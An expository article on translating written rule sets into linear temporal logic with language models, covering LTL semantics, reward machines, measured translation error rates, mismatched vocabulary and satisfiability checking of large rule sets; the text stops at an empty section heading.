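# Consistency and conflict in large sets of rules translated from natural language into temporal logic

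## How written rules become formulas and rewards

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 for specifying concurrent programs, and researchers in planning, robotics and machine learning have since used it to specify what an artificial agent must and must not do. The English rule "every request must eventually be granted" becomes the LTL formula G(request → F granted), which means that at every moment (G), if somebody makes a request, somebody grants it then or later (F). Software can check whether a log of events satisfies such a formula, a solver can check whether the formula is compatible with others, and a compiler can turn it into a reward signal for a learning agent. Language models can now translate English rules into formulas, so a developer can try to formalise a whole handbook or safety policy,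 where an expert would once have formalised a few sentences. But a handbook contains dozens or hundreds of rules, and an agent has to obey them together.

### Propositions, traces and operators

In the formula above, "request" and "granted" are atomic propositions, basic yes-or-no facts about a single moment. A trace is a sequence of states, and each state is the set of atomic propositions that are true at that moment. The trace {request}, {}, {granted} has three steps: somebody asks, nothing happens, somebody grants. LTL joins atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time. With φ and ψ standing for any formulas:

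- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that one.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step. It abbreviates true U φ.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step. It abbreviates ¬F¬φ.

*Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) defines φ U ψ to hold at position i if ψ holds at some position j no earlier than i and φ holds at every position from i up to, but not including, j. Since j may equal i, a grant in the same step as the request satisfies the request rule. The formula also doesn't tie each grant to a particular request, so the trace {request}, {request}, {granted} satisfies it with one grant for two requests. Requiring one grant per request takes more propositions and a longer formula.

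Even a careful human translation can differ greatly from the original sentence. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) gives several rules for a character in a small world modelled on the game Minecraft. "Always avoid zombies" translates directly into G ¬near_zombie. "If it's night time, stay in the shed until daylight" becomes G(is_night → at_shelter), with no U, because "is_night" becomes false at daybreak and the requirement to shelter then lapses. The more literal G(is_night → (at_shelter U daylight)) would need an extra proposition and would require that daylight come, which the character cannot control.

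### Finite and infinite traces

Pnueli's logic describes infinite traces, which suit a server that never shuts down. A robot's shift or a training episode ends, so researchers use LTLf, a variant with the same syntax but finite traces. The formal definitions differ only slightly. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) explains that deleting the condition that positions stay below the length of the trace gives the infinite version.

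Some formulas nevertheless change their meaning. On an infinite trace, G F φ means that φ keeps recurring forever. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it means only that φ holds in the last state, and so does F G φ, which is a stronger property than G F φ on infinite traces. The request rule does not reduce to a condition on the last state, because an "if" separates its G from its F, but the grant must now come by the end of the trace. The finite trace {request}, {}, {} therefore breaks the rule, while an infinite trace that begins with the same three steps can still satisfy it, since the grant may come later.

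The next operator causes more trouble, because the last state of a finite trace has no successor. *LeanLTL* (2025) distinguishes a strong next, which is false at the end of the trace, from a weak next, which is true there. If the rule is "grant every request at the next step", or G(request → X granted), a request in the final step breaks it under strong next but not under weak next. A translator can't tell from the English sentence which is right. The whole rule set also has to use the same convention, because G X true holds on every infinite trace but, with strong next, on no finite trace.

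### From formula to automaton

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, a start state, a table that gives the next state for each state and input, and a set of accepting states. It reads a trace one step at a time and accepts the trace if it finishes in an accepting state. For any LTLf formula, existing tools can build an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. The automaton for the request rule needs only two states, "clear" when no request is open and "waiting" when one is.

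| Current state | What is true in this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| clear | request, without granted | waiting |
| clear | anything else | clear |
| waiting | granted | clear |
| waiting | not granted | waiting |

The automaton starts in "clear", which is also its only accepting state. On the sequence {request}, {}, {granted}, it moves to "waiting", stays there, then returns to "clear" and accepts. This rule needs only two states, but according to Camacho and colleagues, the construction takes double exponential time in the worst case, which starts to matter when many rules go into one automaton.

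An infinite trace has no final state, so *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) uses a Rabin automaton, which accepts or rejects a trace based on which states it visits infinitely often and which only finitely often. The automaton for the request rule can keep the same two states, but it now accepts if it returns to "clear" infinitely often.

### From automaton to reward

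In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its environment is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability p(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a, s′) for each such move, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for a policy, a way of choosing actions in each state, that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities and the reward depend only on the present step, not on what happened earlier.

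A reward for the request rule depends on what happened earlier. A step in which nothing happens is harmless if no request is open and bad if one is, and the state of the environment may not record whether one is open. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) proposed the reward machine, a finite automaton that reads events and gives rewards according to its current state. A longer treatment, *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), defines it as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is the set of machine states, u₀ the start state and F the set of terminal states (not the temporal operator "eventually"). The function δᵤ gives the next machine state and δᵣ the reward. A separate labelling function determines which propositions are true at each move in the environment, so the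 machine can read "request" or "granted" where the agent's sensors deliver only pixels or coordinates.

The running example for reward machines is an agent that fetches coffee for an office without stepping on the decorations. The machine starts in a state that gives no reward and moves to another once the agent has the coffee. From there, reaching the office earns a reward of 1, while breaking a decoration at any point ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the office therefore earns 1 or 0 depending on the machine's state, so the agent has to take that state into account as well as its own position. Once it does, the reward is Markovian again over pairs of environment state and machine state, and standard learning algorithms apply. A reward machine has finite memory, so it cannot keep an unlimited count of how often something has happened.

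Camacho and colleagues describe turning a formula into a reward machine by building the automaton and then attaching rewards to it. *Skill Machines* (2022) follows a common convention of giving a reward of 1 on accepting transitions and 0 on all others. Applied to the request rule, this gives 1 for every step that ends in "clear", which is close to what the rule requires but not the same. Two ten-step episodes with no discounting show the difference. In one, nothing happens for nine steps and a request arrives at the tenth, so the agent receives a total of 9 even though the episode violates the formula. In the other, a request arrives at the first step and the agent grants it at the tenth, so the agent receives only 1 even though the episode satisfies the formula. A designer can make the reward match the formula by giving it once, at the end of the episode, but the agent then gets far less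 feedback to learn from.

For infinite traces, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) translates a formula into a reward machine whose rewards the agent averages over the long run. A policy that maximizes this average also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula.

Language models can be used in this chain after the formula as well as before it. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a language model produces automata directly, and an algorithm uses them to construct a reward machine, keeping only those that agree with the traces the agent has collected so far. This can catch an automaton that misdescribes the task. But the check only works if the environment already gives the right reward, and a written policy does not supply such an environment.

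### Rules with deadlines and exceptions

Much of the research on sets of rules for robots and software agents uses a notation closer to English than LTL. SLEEC rules, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules, come out of an effort by philosophers, lawyers and engineers to turn principles such as privacy or autonomy into instructions that a machine can carry out. They leave the system's overall goals alone and fix how it should respond to particular circumstances, as *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains. The basic form is:

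**when** trigger **then** response **within** time **unless** defeater

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give this example of a rule for a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home: "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater". Names that start with a capital letter are events, which happen at an instant, while the others are measures, which the robot can look up at any time. If the meal time arrives and the user is free, the robot has ten minutes to announce it. If the user is busy with something private, the "unless" clause, called a defeater, replaces the announcement with a later reminder. If a defeater has no replacement, the rule lapses. When the conditions of several defeaters are true, the outermost one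 decides, so their order sets their priority. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, describe another keyword, "otherwise", which specifies what the system must do after missing a deadline.

SLEEC deadlines are given in minutes, but LTL measures time in steps. If one step lasts one minute, LTL can express a short deadline by nesting X. For example, "grant every request within two minutes" becomes G(request → (granted ∨ X(granted ∨ X granted))). The original request rule has no deadline, so a monitor can never report that it has been broken, because the request could still be granted later. With the two-minute deadline, a monitor can report a violation as soon as the deadline is missed. Feng and colleagues use a normalised form that rewrites defeaters as ordinary conditions, so defeaters need no new operator. The meal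 rule, for example, becomes one rule for when the user is free and another for when the user is occupied.

The existing SLEEC tools mostly don't use LTL. Some translate the rules into a timed process algebra, a notation for describing communicating programs, and others into a form of first-order logic. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) represents the rules in a form that general-purpose logic solvers can handle. Much the same problems arise between rules in all of these formalisms, so results on SLEEC rules are relevant to LTL rule sets too. However, people usually write SLEEC rules in consultation with ethicists, lawyers and users, and a language model's translations may fail in other ways.

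### Many rules at once

Researchers normally read a rule set as the conjunction φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, with "and" joining the rules. Kasenberg and Scheutz do this for a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms, their word for rules. Among other things, the robot must keep the rooms clean, avoid damage to itself and let no human come to harm. Their formulas contain no symbol for "ought", and a formula is binding because it belongs to the set.

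*On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) defines the language of a formula as the set of traces that satisfy it. The language of a conjunction is the overlap of the languages of its parts, so adding a rule can remove permitted traces but never restore them. An "unless" clause creates an exception by weakening the rule that contains it, but a separate rule that grants permission does not lift a prohibition elsewhere in the set.

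A constructed example shows how fast the room can shrink. With the two propositions "request" and "granted" there are 16 different traces of two steps. Suppose that an office has three rules:

1. Every request must eventually be granted: G(request → F granted).
2. Nobody may grant what nobody has requested: G(granted → request).
3. Nobody may grant a request in the very step in which it arrives: G ¬(request ∧ granted).

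Rule 1 permits 11 of the 16 traces. Rules 1 and 2 together permit 5, and all three permit only the trace in which nothing happens. Even on longer traces, the three formulas hold together only if nobody ever makes a request. The error is in the formula for rule 2, which requires a request at the same moment as the grant, whereas the English requires only an earlier one. A better version, (¬granted U request) ∨ G ¬granted, rules out any grant before the first request and permits the obvious trace {request}, {granted}, which the faulty formula excludes. Yet the faulty formula looks reasonable on its own, and a solver would report that the three rules are satisfiable, meaning that at least one trace obeys them all.

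An agent in a real environment cannot produce many of the traces that the logic permits. Kasenberg and Scheutz compute the policy with the highest probability of obeying the whole conjunction of rules, and they note that this probability may be zero. In that case, a robot that breaks one minor rule once scores the same as a robot that constantly breaks all of them. Maximizing the probability then gives the agent no reason to follow even the rules that were never in conflict.

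Evaluations of translation usually grade one rule at a time, comparing each formula with a reference formula or a person's judgement. A translator can score well on this test and still produce a rule set that forbids everything useful, as the office rules do after a single slip. The agent has to follow all the rules at once, so we also need to know how consistent a large set of separately translated rules is, and what can be done when the rules conflict.

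## Translation errors and mismatched vocabulary across a rule set

In the office example, one badly translated rule was enough to rule out every request. Several groups have measured how often language models make such errors. The formulas in a rule set also have to use the same words for the same facts. If one rule uses "granted" and another uses "approved" for the same fact, a solver treats the two as unrelated and misses any conflict that depends on their meaning the same thing.

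### Accuracy on single rules

Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*. They gave seven language models 447 English sentences, 306 from a benchmark built around common misunderstandings of LTL and 141 from textbooks, and told the models which atomic propositions to use. They then used NuSMV, a program that checks temporal-logic formulas, to test whether the model's formula and a reference formula imply each other. Two formulas that do are satisfied by exactly the same traces, even if they are written differently.

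On average across all models and prompts, only 24.37% of the formulas passed, but this probably understates how well the models translate. In each run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, more than 400 comparisons could not be completed because the formula was malformed or used the wrong propositions, which seems to have lowered the percentages. In Claude's best run, 269 formulas were equivalent to the reference and 145 were not. The equivalent formulas make up 65% of the completed comparisons, but the listed accuracy is 33%. GPT-4o, which had few incomplete comparisons, scored between 49% and 55%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 61% and 64%.

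Danso and colleagues' detailed results only weakly support their conclusion that having models write formulas as Python objects instead of plain text substantially improves translation. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash only with the Python format, and the two models they tested with every format gained at most about five points from it over a detailed text prompt.

Most errors involve temporal operators. The models confuse G with F, or misplace an operator when one temporal condition sits inside another. A parser can't catch these mistakes because the formula is still well-formed.

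A mistranslated formula that is too weak permits traces that the English rule forbids, so it can hide a real conflict. One that is too strong can create a conflict that the English rules don't contain, as the faulty office rule did whenever somebody made a request. Danso and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 56 of the tricky sentences, and their percentages for one of the prompts correspond to 54 scored formulas. Going by the paper's definitions, 25 of these were equivalent to the reference, 14 were too weak, 4 were too strong, and 11 were too weak in some ways and too strong in others.

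Industrial requirements are longer and more deeply nested than textbook sentences. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems and had two experts judge each translation. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o found 98.5% of the atomic propositions but produced 49 correct formulas (43.8%), so its errors were mostly in how it combined the propositions.

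Their method, Req2LTL, therefore splits the work between a language model and ordinary software. The model breaks a requirement down into a tree, starting with its overall scope (such as "always" or "in navigation mode"), then the conditions and time relations inside that scope, and finally the basic facts. The software checks the tree and turns it into a formula by fixed rules, so the formula is always well-formed. Req2LTL raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 88.4% and DeepSeek-V3's from 34.8% to 86.6%. When GPT-4o had to build the tree in a single step, its accuracy dropped to 58.9%. Engineers who looked at diagrams of the trees took at most ten minutes to correct the 13 formulas that were still wrong. However, Ma and colleagues left out requirements with explicit deadlines such as "within 5 seconds", which are common in SLEEC rules.

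Newer models are not always more accurate. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, given twenty worked examples, mistranslated between 50% and 65% of the LTL sentences in another benchmark, depending on their complexity. Some of these errors may be due to the benchmark itself, since 114 of its sentences appear with conflicting reference formulas. A much smaller model that other researchers fine-tuned for the task errs only about 2% of the time, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in learning the benchmark's conventions.

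| Sentences | Translator | Correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricky and textbook sentences | GPT-4o | 49–55% | Danso and colleagues |
| Tricky and textbook sentences | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Python format | 61–64% | Danso and colleagues |
| 56 tricky sentences, propositions given | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46–54% | Danso and colleagues |
| Aerospace requirements | GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44% | Ma and colleagues |
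| Aerospace requirements | GPT-4o with Req2LTL | 88% | Ma and colleagues |
| LTL benchmark | GPT-5.2, twenty examples | 35–50% | Wang and colleagues |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the newest translators in these evaluations. Stronger models have appeared since, so current error rates may be lower.

### From one rule to a hundred

If a translator gets each rule right with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets all n rules in a set right with probability pⁿ. For 100 rules, that probability is about 0.6% at 95% accuracy per rule and about 37% at 99%. At the 88.4% accuracy that Req2LTL achieved, it is about 4 in a million, and even a set of ten rules would be entirely correct only 29% of the time. To have an even chance of getting all 100 rules right, the translator would need 99.3% accuracy per rule.

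Finding conflicts means comparing rules with each other, so one wrong formula is used in many comparisons. A set of 100 rules has 4,950 pairs, and if five of the formulas are wrong, 485 of those pairs include at least one of them. Some translation errors do no harm because they concern cases that never come up.

Translation errors are unlikely to be independent. Handbooks repeat phrases, and a translator that misreads a phrase once will probably misread it again. In one aerospace requirement from Ma and colleagues, the control system must begin adjusting its heading "as soon as possible" after a command. The experts wanted X ("at the next step"), but Req2LTL produced F ("eventually"), which sets no limit on the delay. If thirty rules in an emergency manual use that phrase, the same error may remove the time limit from all thirty.

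The word "unless" carries a similar risk. In another of these requirements, a navigation system must average the angles from two modules unless it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. GPT-4o treated the exceptions as extra conditions:

G((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → average)

The experts read "unless" as "until":

G(dual → (average U (single ∨ gps)))

Ma and colleagues count the first formula as wrong, but it is arguably defensible, since Camacho and colleagues also left U out of their rule about sheltering at night. The experts' U requires that once the system uses both modules, it must eventually switch to one or regain GPS, just as "until daylight" would have required daylight to come eventually. If another rule forbids the switch and the signal never returns, the experts' formula produces a conflict and GPT-4o's does not. Either convention may work, but mixing them in one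 rule set can create unintended conflicts.

Repeated phrases change the chance that a whole rule set is translated correctly. Suppose that each of 100 rules contains one of ten difficult phrases, that each phrase appears in ten rules, and that the translator misreads each phrase independently with probability 5%, in the same way every time. Accuracy per rule is still 95%, and the expected number of wrong formulas is still five. But the whole set is correct with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, compared with 0.6% if errors were independent across rules. In the other 40% of cases, at least ten formulas are wrong. If we know only that each of the 100 rules has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that the whole set is right could be anything from 0 to 95%. We therefore can't infer much about a rule set from accuracy on single sentences unless we also know how the errors cluster, and these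 evaluations score each sentence separately.

Shared errors are also harder to detect. A solver checks the formulas against each other, so it may find no conflict among thirty formulas that contain the same mistake. Translating each rule several times and looking for disagreement does not help much either. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 translate each sentence five times into signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL with explicit time intervals. Where the five versions disagreed, 77.8% of the translations were wrong, but where they agreed, 37.5% were still wrong.

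An error shared by many formulas is easy to fix once somebody has found it. A reviewer who checks one rule for each difficult phrase, instead of a random sample of rules, can correct a whole group of formulas by settling how to translate that phrase.

### Withholding doubtful translations

A translator could also withhold a formula that looks unreliable. Wang and colleagues add such a step to GPT-5.2. One language model turns the formula back into English, and another rates how well the result matches the original sentence. Each sentence's doubt score S is the average of this rating and the agreement among the five translations.

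To decide how much doubt is too much, the method uses n calibration sentences with known translations. Let zᵢ be 1 if the translation of sentence i is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a threshold τ, the share of calibration sentences with a wrong translation that the method would accept is

R(τ) = (1/n) × (the sum of zᵢ over all sentences with Sᵢ ≤ τ)

The method then picks the highest threshold for which

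(n/(n+1)) × R(τ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

The user chooses a risk budget α. If new sentences come from the same source as the calibration sentences, the method accepts a wrong translation of a new sentence with probability at most α. A separate filter rejects sentences that look too different from the calibration sentences.

The budget limits wrong accepted formulas as a share of all sentences submitted, which is much weaker than limiting them as a share of formulas accepted. With a budget of 10%, the method accepted 34.7% of the STL translations. At that rate, it would accept about 35 formulas from 100 rules, and around ten of them could be wrong. GPT-5.2 made so many errors on the LTL sentences that the method accepted nothing at this budget.

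A rule set needs a far smaller budget. With 100 rules, the probability of accepting at least one wrong formula is at most 100α, whether or not the errors are independent. A budget of 0.1% would give at least a 90% chance that every accepted formula is right. But no threshold can meet that budget with fewer than 999 calibration sentences, however good the doubt score is, because of the term 1/(n+1). With 600 STL sentences, the lowest budget Wang and colleagues could guarantee was 4.8%. Somebody also has to translate every withheld rule by hand, since a solver can't find conflicts with a rule that is missing from the set.

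### Different words for the same fact

Even a set of 100 correct formulas can hide a conflict. Suppose that an office has these two rules:

1. Grant every request at the next step: G(request → X granted).
2. Never approve anything in the step after a request: G(request → X ¬approved).

If "grant" and "approve" mean the same thing in this office, every request causes a violation. Yet the trace {request}, {granted} satisfies both formulas. A solver would find the conflict if both formulas used the same proposition, or if the set included the linking axiom G(granted ↔ approved).

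Evaluations of translation mostly avoid this problem. Danso and colleagues supplied the propositions in their main test because NuSMV can't meaningfully compare formulas that use different ones. They also tested 56 security requirements, on matters such as logins and sessions, without supplying the propositions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score then fell from 53% to 47% with one prompt and from 59% to 40% with another, but rose from 38% to 44% with a third. They conclude that vocabulary matters more for security rules than for general ones. The evidence is thin. Judging by the percentages, each score seems to rest on only 32 to 36 formulas, so a single formula shifts it by about three points. People also matched the model's propositions to the reference by hand before scoring, and a large rule set would still need that matching done.

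Propositions can also be too coarse. "Mary will not join the team and will not play the flute" should become ¬p ∧ ¬q, with one proposition for the team and one for the flute. Several models turned the whole sentence into a single proposition. If another rule requires Mary to play the flute, a solver cannot detect the conflict, because the first formula has no separate proposition for playing the flute.

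A shared glossary can prevent much of this. Danso and colleagues recommend that translators accept a list of phrases with their propositions, though they note that many models stray from such a list unless the software restricts their output. It also helps to keep some structure inside the propositions, as Req2LTL does by recording the component, variable, comparison and value for each one. A solver that can do arithmetic can then detect that "temperature > 50" and "temperature < 40" exclude each other, which it could not do if the propositions were just named "hot" and "cool".

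### Linking different facts

Two rules can also conflict because they concern different facts that cannot go together. Feng and colleagues give this example in SLEEC notation:

- when BatteryLow then MuteNotifications
- when BatteryLow then SendUserWarning

A purely formal check finds no conflict, because the rules allow the device to mute its notifications and send the warning at the same moment. In practice, the user would never notice the warning. The axiom G ¬(MuteNotifications ∧ SendUserWarning) adds this missing knowledge. With it, no trace in which the battery runs low satisfies the rules. Traces in which the battery never runs low still satisfy them, so the solver has to search specifically for a trace that contains BatteryLow to reveal the conflict.

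Feng and colleagues use a language model to propose such axioms, in an approach called RAINCOAT. The work dates from 2024 and used GPT-4. People wrote the rules themselves and the language model suggested only the links between events and measures, so the results do not cover rules that a language model has translated. These are some of the possible relations, with a rough equivalent in LTL:

| Relation | Example | LTL axiom |
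|---|---|---|
| hypernym | drinking water is drinking a liquid | G(DrinkWater → DrinkLiquid) |
| isContradictoryWith | nobody can open and close a door at once | G ¬(OpeningDoor ∧ ClosingDoor) |
| happensBefore | closing a door comes before locking it | (¬LockingDoor U (ClosingDoor ∧ ¬LockingDoor)) ∨ G ¬LockingDoor |
| equal | patients are the only clients | G(CallPatient ↔ CallClients) |
| forbids | a car cannot speed up in water | G(inWater → ¬CarStartSpeeding) |
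| induces | collecting consent means having it | G(CollectConsent → consentObtained) |

In the first step, extraction, the language model receives the names of all events and measures, a definition and an example for each relation, and a fixed format for its answers. It must justify each verdict before giving it, which led to fewer contradictory answers in early trials. Feng and colleagues also asked for confidence scores at first, but found them artificial and unstable. The model tended to report relations that didn't exist, so they added the examples to show the limits of each relation.

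Next, a filter removes links that contradict each other. If GPT-4 outputs that closing a door happens before locking it, and also that every closing is at the same moment a locking, the filter derives from the first link that the second is false and deletes the second. The filter can also derive new links, which the software then prompts the model to confirm. For example, if drinking water is drinking a liquid, and nobody can drink a liquid while speaking, then nobody can drink water while speaking. Rejections override acceptances and a rejected link is never restored, which guarantees that the process ends. The filter detects only contradictions, so it keeps any false link that doesn't contradict another link.

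The people who wrote the rules therefore make the final check of the links, marking each remaining one as correct or incorrect. A solver then checks the rules and approved links for conflicts, and the same people rewrite any rules that conflict. If they change the events or measures, the search for links starts again. Feng and colleagues tried this on real-world cases with five people from non-technical fields and report that the process ended after one to three rounds.

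Review becomes harder as the vocabulary grows. A handbook with 100 events has 4,950 pairs, and the language model has to judge several relations for each pair. If it wrongly labeled 1% of the pairs contradictory, reviewers would have to find about 50 false contradictions, plus any errors in the other relations.

Some conflicts can't be detected with only a link between two events. If the battery rules allowed ten minutes for each response, the device could mute its notifications first and send the warning five minutes later. An axiom that only forbids the two events at the same moment would no longer reveal a conflict, although the user would still miss the warning. The rule set would have to record that notifications stay muted until somebody turns them back on, and that no warning gets through in the meantime. RAINCOAT can express both facts, but they connect events with measures, and people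 have to write links of that type themselves. It has no relation for limits that involve three actions. For example, a robot with two arms may be able to do any two of carrying a tray, opening a door and supporting a patient, but not all three at once.

### When a link is wrong

The solver can miss real conflicts when a link between events is missing, and report spurious ones when a link is false. Feng and colleagues describe how a link can lead to a change in a rule for DAISY, a robot that examines patients. The rule is "when MeetingUser then ExamineState". If the rule set also contains a link that makes these two events mutually exclusive, the solver reports a conflict every time the rule applies, and lists both the rule and the link as causes. The suggested repair is to give the robot ten minutes for the examination. This makes sense if the link is true, but if the robot can examine people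 as it meets them, the repair loosens a good rule unnecessarily.

A link can also be correct only in some settings. GPT-4 suggested that "MeetingUser" and "MeetingPatient" are the same event, and the reviewers agreed because patients are DAISY's only users. If a hospital later lets nurses use the robot, the link would apply every rule about meeting patients to nurses too. The robot would then have to examine each nurse it meets, which would conflict with any rule against examining staff.

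False links can even make a rule set look safer than it is, because every axiom removes traces from the analysis. Suppose a language model proposes the link "CollectConsent happensBefore StoreData". This normally happens in a well-run office, but it is a rule that somebody has to enforce. LTL has no symbol for "ought", so the fact and the rule are the same formula. If that formula enters the set as a fact, the solver will report that the system can never store data without consent. It will also report the actual consent rule as redundant, because the rest of the set already implies it. Somebody may then delete the rule, leaving nothing in the set that requires the agent to ask for consent.

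Developers can guard against this by keeping links and rules in separate lists and checking the links against real logs. If a log shows that the system stored data without consent, a link from storing data to having consent is false, and developers have to remove it. A rule requiring consent would still stand, since the log would only show that the system had broken it.

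## Finding rule sets that no behaviour can satisfy

Once the formulas use the same words for the same facts, a solver can test whether at least one trace obeys all of them. The test needs no model of the agent or its surroundings, so a developer can run it as soon as the formulas exist and repeat it whenever somebody adds or rewords a rule. Passing does not guarantee that a system could obey the rules whatever its environment did, a stronger property called realizability. But a rule set that fails is certainly defective, because no behaviour complies with it.

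### Using a model checker

Engineers use model checkers to verify designs. A model checker takes a model of a system and a formula, and searches for a trace that the system can produce and that breaks the formula. If it finds one, it outputs the trace as a counterexample. Rozier and Vardi (2007), in *LTL satisfiability checking*, use the same programs to find out whether formulas are consistent:

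1. Join the formulas with "and" into one long formula Φ.
2. Build a universal model, which can produce every possible trace over the atomic propositions in Φ.
3. Ask the model checker whether every trace of this model satisfies ¬Φ.
4. If the model checker finds a counterexample, that trace breaks ¬Φ and therefore satisfies Φ, so the rule set is consistent. If there is no counterexample, no trace satisfies Φ.

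Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, use three short rules to test a translation system:

1. Every request must be granted: G(request → F granted).
2. Requests will not be granted: G ¬granted.
3. Some request will be made: F request.

The universal model for these rules has four states: {}, {request}, {granted} and {request, granted}. It can move from any state to any other or stay where it is. For rules 1 and 3, the model checker could return the trace {request}, {granted}, followed by {} forever. It finds no trace that satisfies all three rules. Rule 3 requires a request at some point, which puts the two-state automaton for rule 1 into "waiting". Only a grant would return it to "clear", and rule 2 forbids grants, so the automaton stays in "waiting" forever and never accepts.

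Most model checkers work on infinite traces, but a translation lets them handle finite ones. Roveri, Di Ciccio and colleagues (2022) describe one in *Computing unsatisfiable cores for LTLf specifications*. It adds a proposition "end", requires it to become true eventually and then stay true, and rewrites each formula so that only the steps before "end" becomes true count. Rule 1 becomes G((request → F(granted ∧ ¬end)) ∨ end). A developer should also require "end" to be false at the first step. Otherwise an empty trace satisfies every rule that starts with G, and almost any handbook would pass the consistency check.

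### Hard in theory, often easy in practice

To answer the question in step 3, the model checker turns Φ into an automaton and looks for a trace that the automaton accepts. The number of states can grow exponentially with the length of Φ. An algorithm can use far less memory by not storing all the states at once, but it may still take exponential time. Rozier and Vardi note in *A Multi-Encoding Approach for LTL Symbolic Satisfiability Checking* that LTL satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, which means that an algorithm can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable with polynomial memory.

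Checking a rule set for consistency is also an unusual use of a model checker. *A traditional tree-style tableau for LTL* (2016) cites a model-checking algorithm whose running time is exponential in the size of the formula but only linear in the size of the system model. This suits engineers, who usually check a short formula against a large system. In a consistency check, the model allows every behaviour and the formula contains every rule, so the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the rule set.

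Practical rule sets rarely come near the worst case. In *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas*, Ielo, Mazzotta and colleagues (2024) studied 2,079 unsatisfiable formulas from 15 families used to test solvers. The shortest finite trace that satisfies a formula with n subformulas can have up to 2ⁿ steps. But where they could list every conflict, they needed traces of at most 41 steps, and in several families a single step was enough. The three request rules are just as simple. A one-step trace can satisfy any two of them but not all three, and the solver then only has to confirm that longer traces can't satisfy all three either.

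Solvers take several approaches to the search:

| Approach | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit model checking | builds the automaton state by state and searches it | SPIN, SPOT |
| Symbolic model checking | describes large sets of states with compact Boolean expressions | NuSMV, CadenceSMV |
| SAT-based solving | hands parts of the search to a solver for ordinary propositional logic | aalta |
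| Tableau | splits each formula into what must hold now and what must hold from the next step on | pltl, leviathan |
| Temporal resolution | derives new formulas from old ones until a contradiction appears | TRP++ |

In Rozier and Vardi's 2007 experiments, symbolic model checking clearly outperformed explicit model checking. Li, Zhu and colleagues report in *SAT-based explicit LTL reasoning and its application to satisfiability checking* that their later SAT-based solver significantly outperformed existing solvers. But no approach is best in every case. Rozier and Vardi tried 30 ways of encoding formulas for a symbolic model checker and found none that was best across their tests, so their tool PANDA runs several in parallel and stops when one finishes. Polsat does the same with whole solvers, and *Fast LTL Satisfiability Checking by SAT Solvers* (2014) reports that adding a new SAT-based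 method made Polsat significantly faster.

Solvers can also be wrong. Most of the programs that Rozier and Vardi tested for translating formulas into automata were research prototypes, and they often gave incorrect results without warning. A developer can easily check a "satisfiable" answer by evaluating each rule on the trace that the solver returns. An "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no such trace, so it makes sense to run a second solver of a different type before rewriting a policy because of it.

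### Conflicts that pairwise checks miss

The three request rules conflict only as a group:

| Rules | A trace that obeys them |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | {} forever |
| 1 and 3 | {request}, {granted}, then {} forever |
| 2 and 3 | {request}, then {} forever |
| 1, 2 and 3 | none |

A tool that compares rules two at a time would therefore report no problem. A set of 100 rules has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3,921,225 groups of four. At a tenth of a second per check, the pairs would take about eight minutes, the triples about 4.5 hours and the groups of four about 4.5 days. These checks would still miss any conflict that arises only among five or more rules.

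One check of the whole set covers every group of rules within it. Adding rules can only remove traces, so if the whole set is satisfiable, every group is too.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because rule 3 is a prediction that somebody will make a request, not an instruction, and a handbook would normally leave it out. Without rule 3, the other two rules are satisfiable, but like the faulty office rules, only as long as nobody makes a request. *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution* (Schuppan, 2015) describes how a developer can detect such conflicts by adding a scenario to the rules as an extra formula, such as F request, and checking whether the set is still satisfiable. This method tests only the scenarios that somebody thinks to write down.

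### Finding the rules responsible

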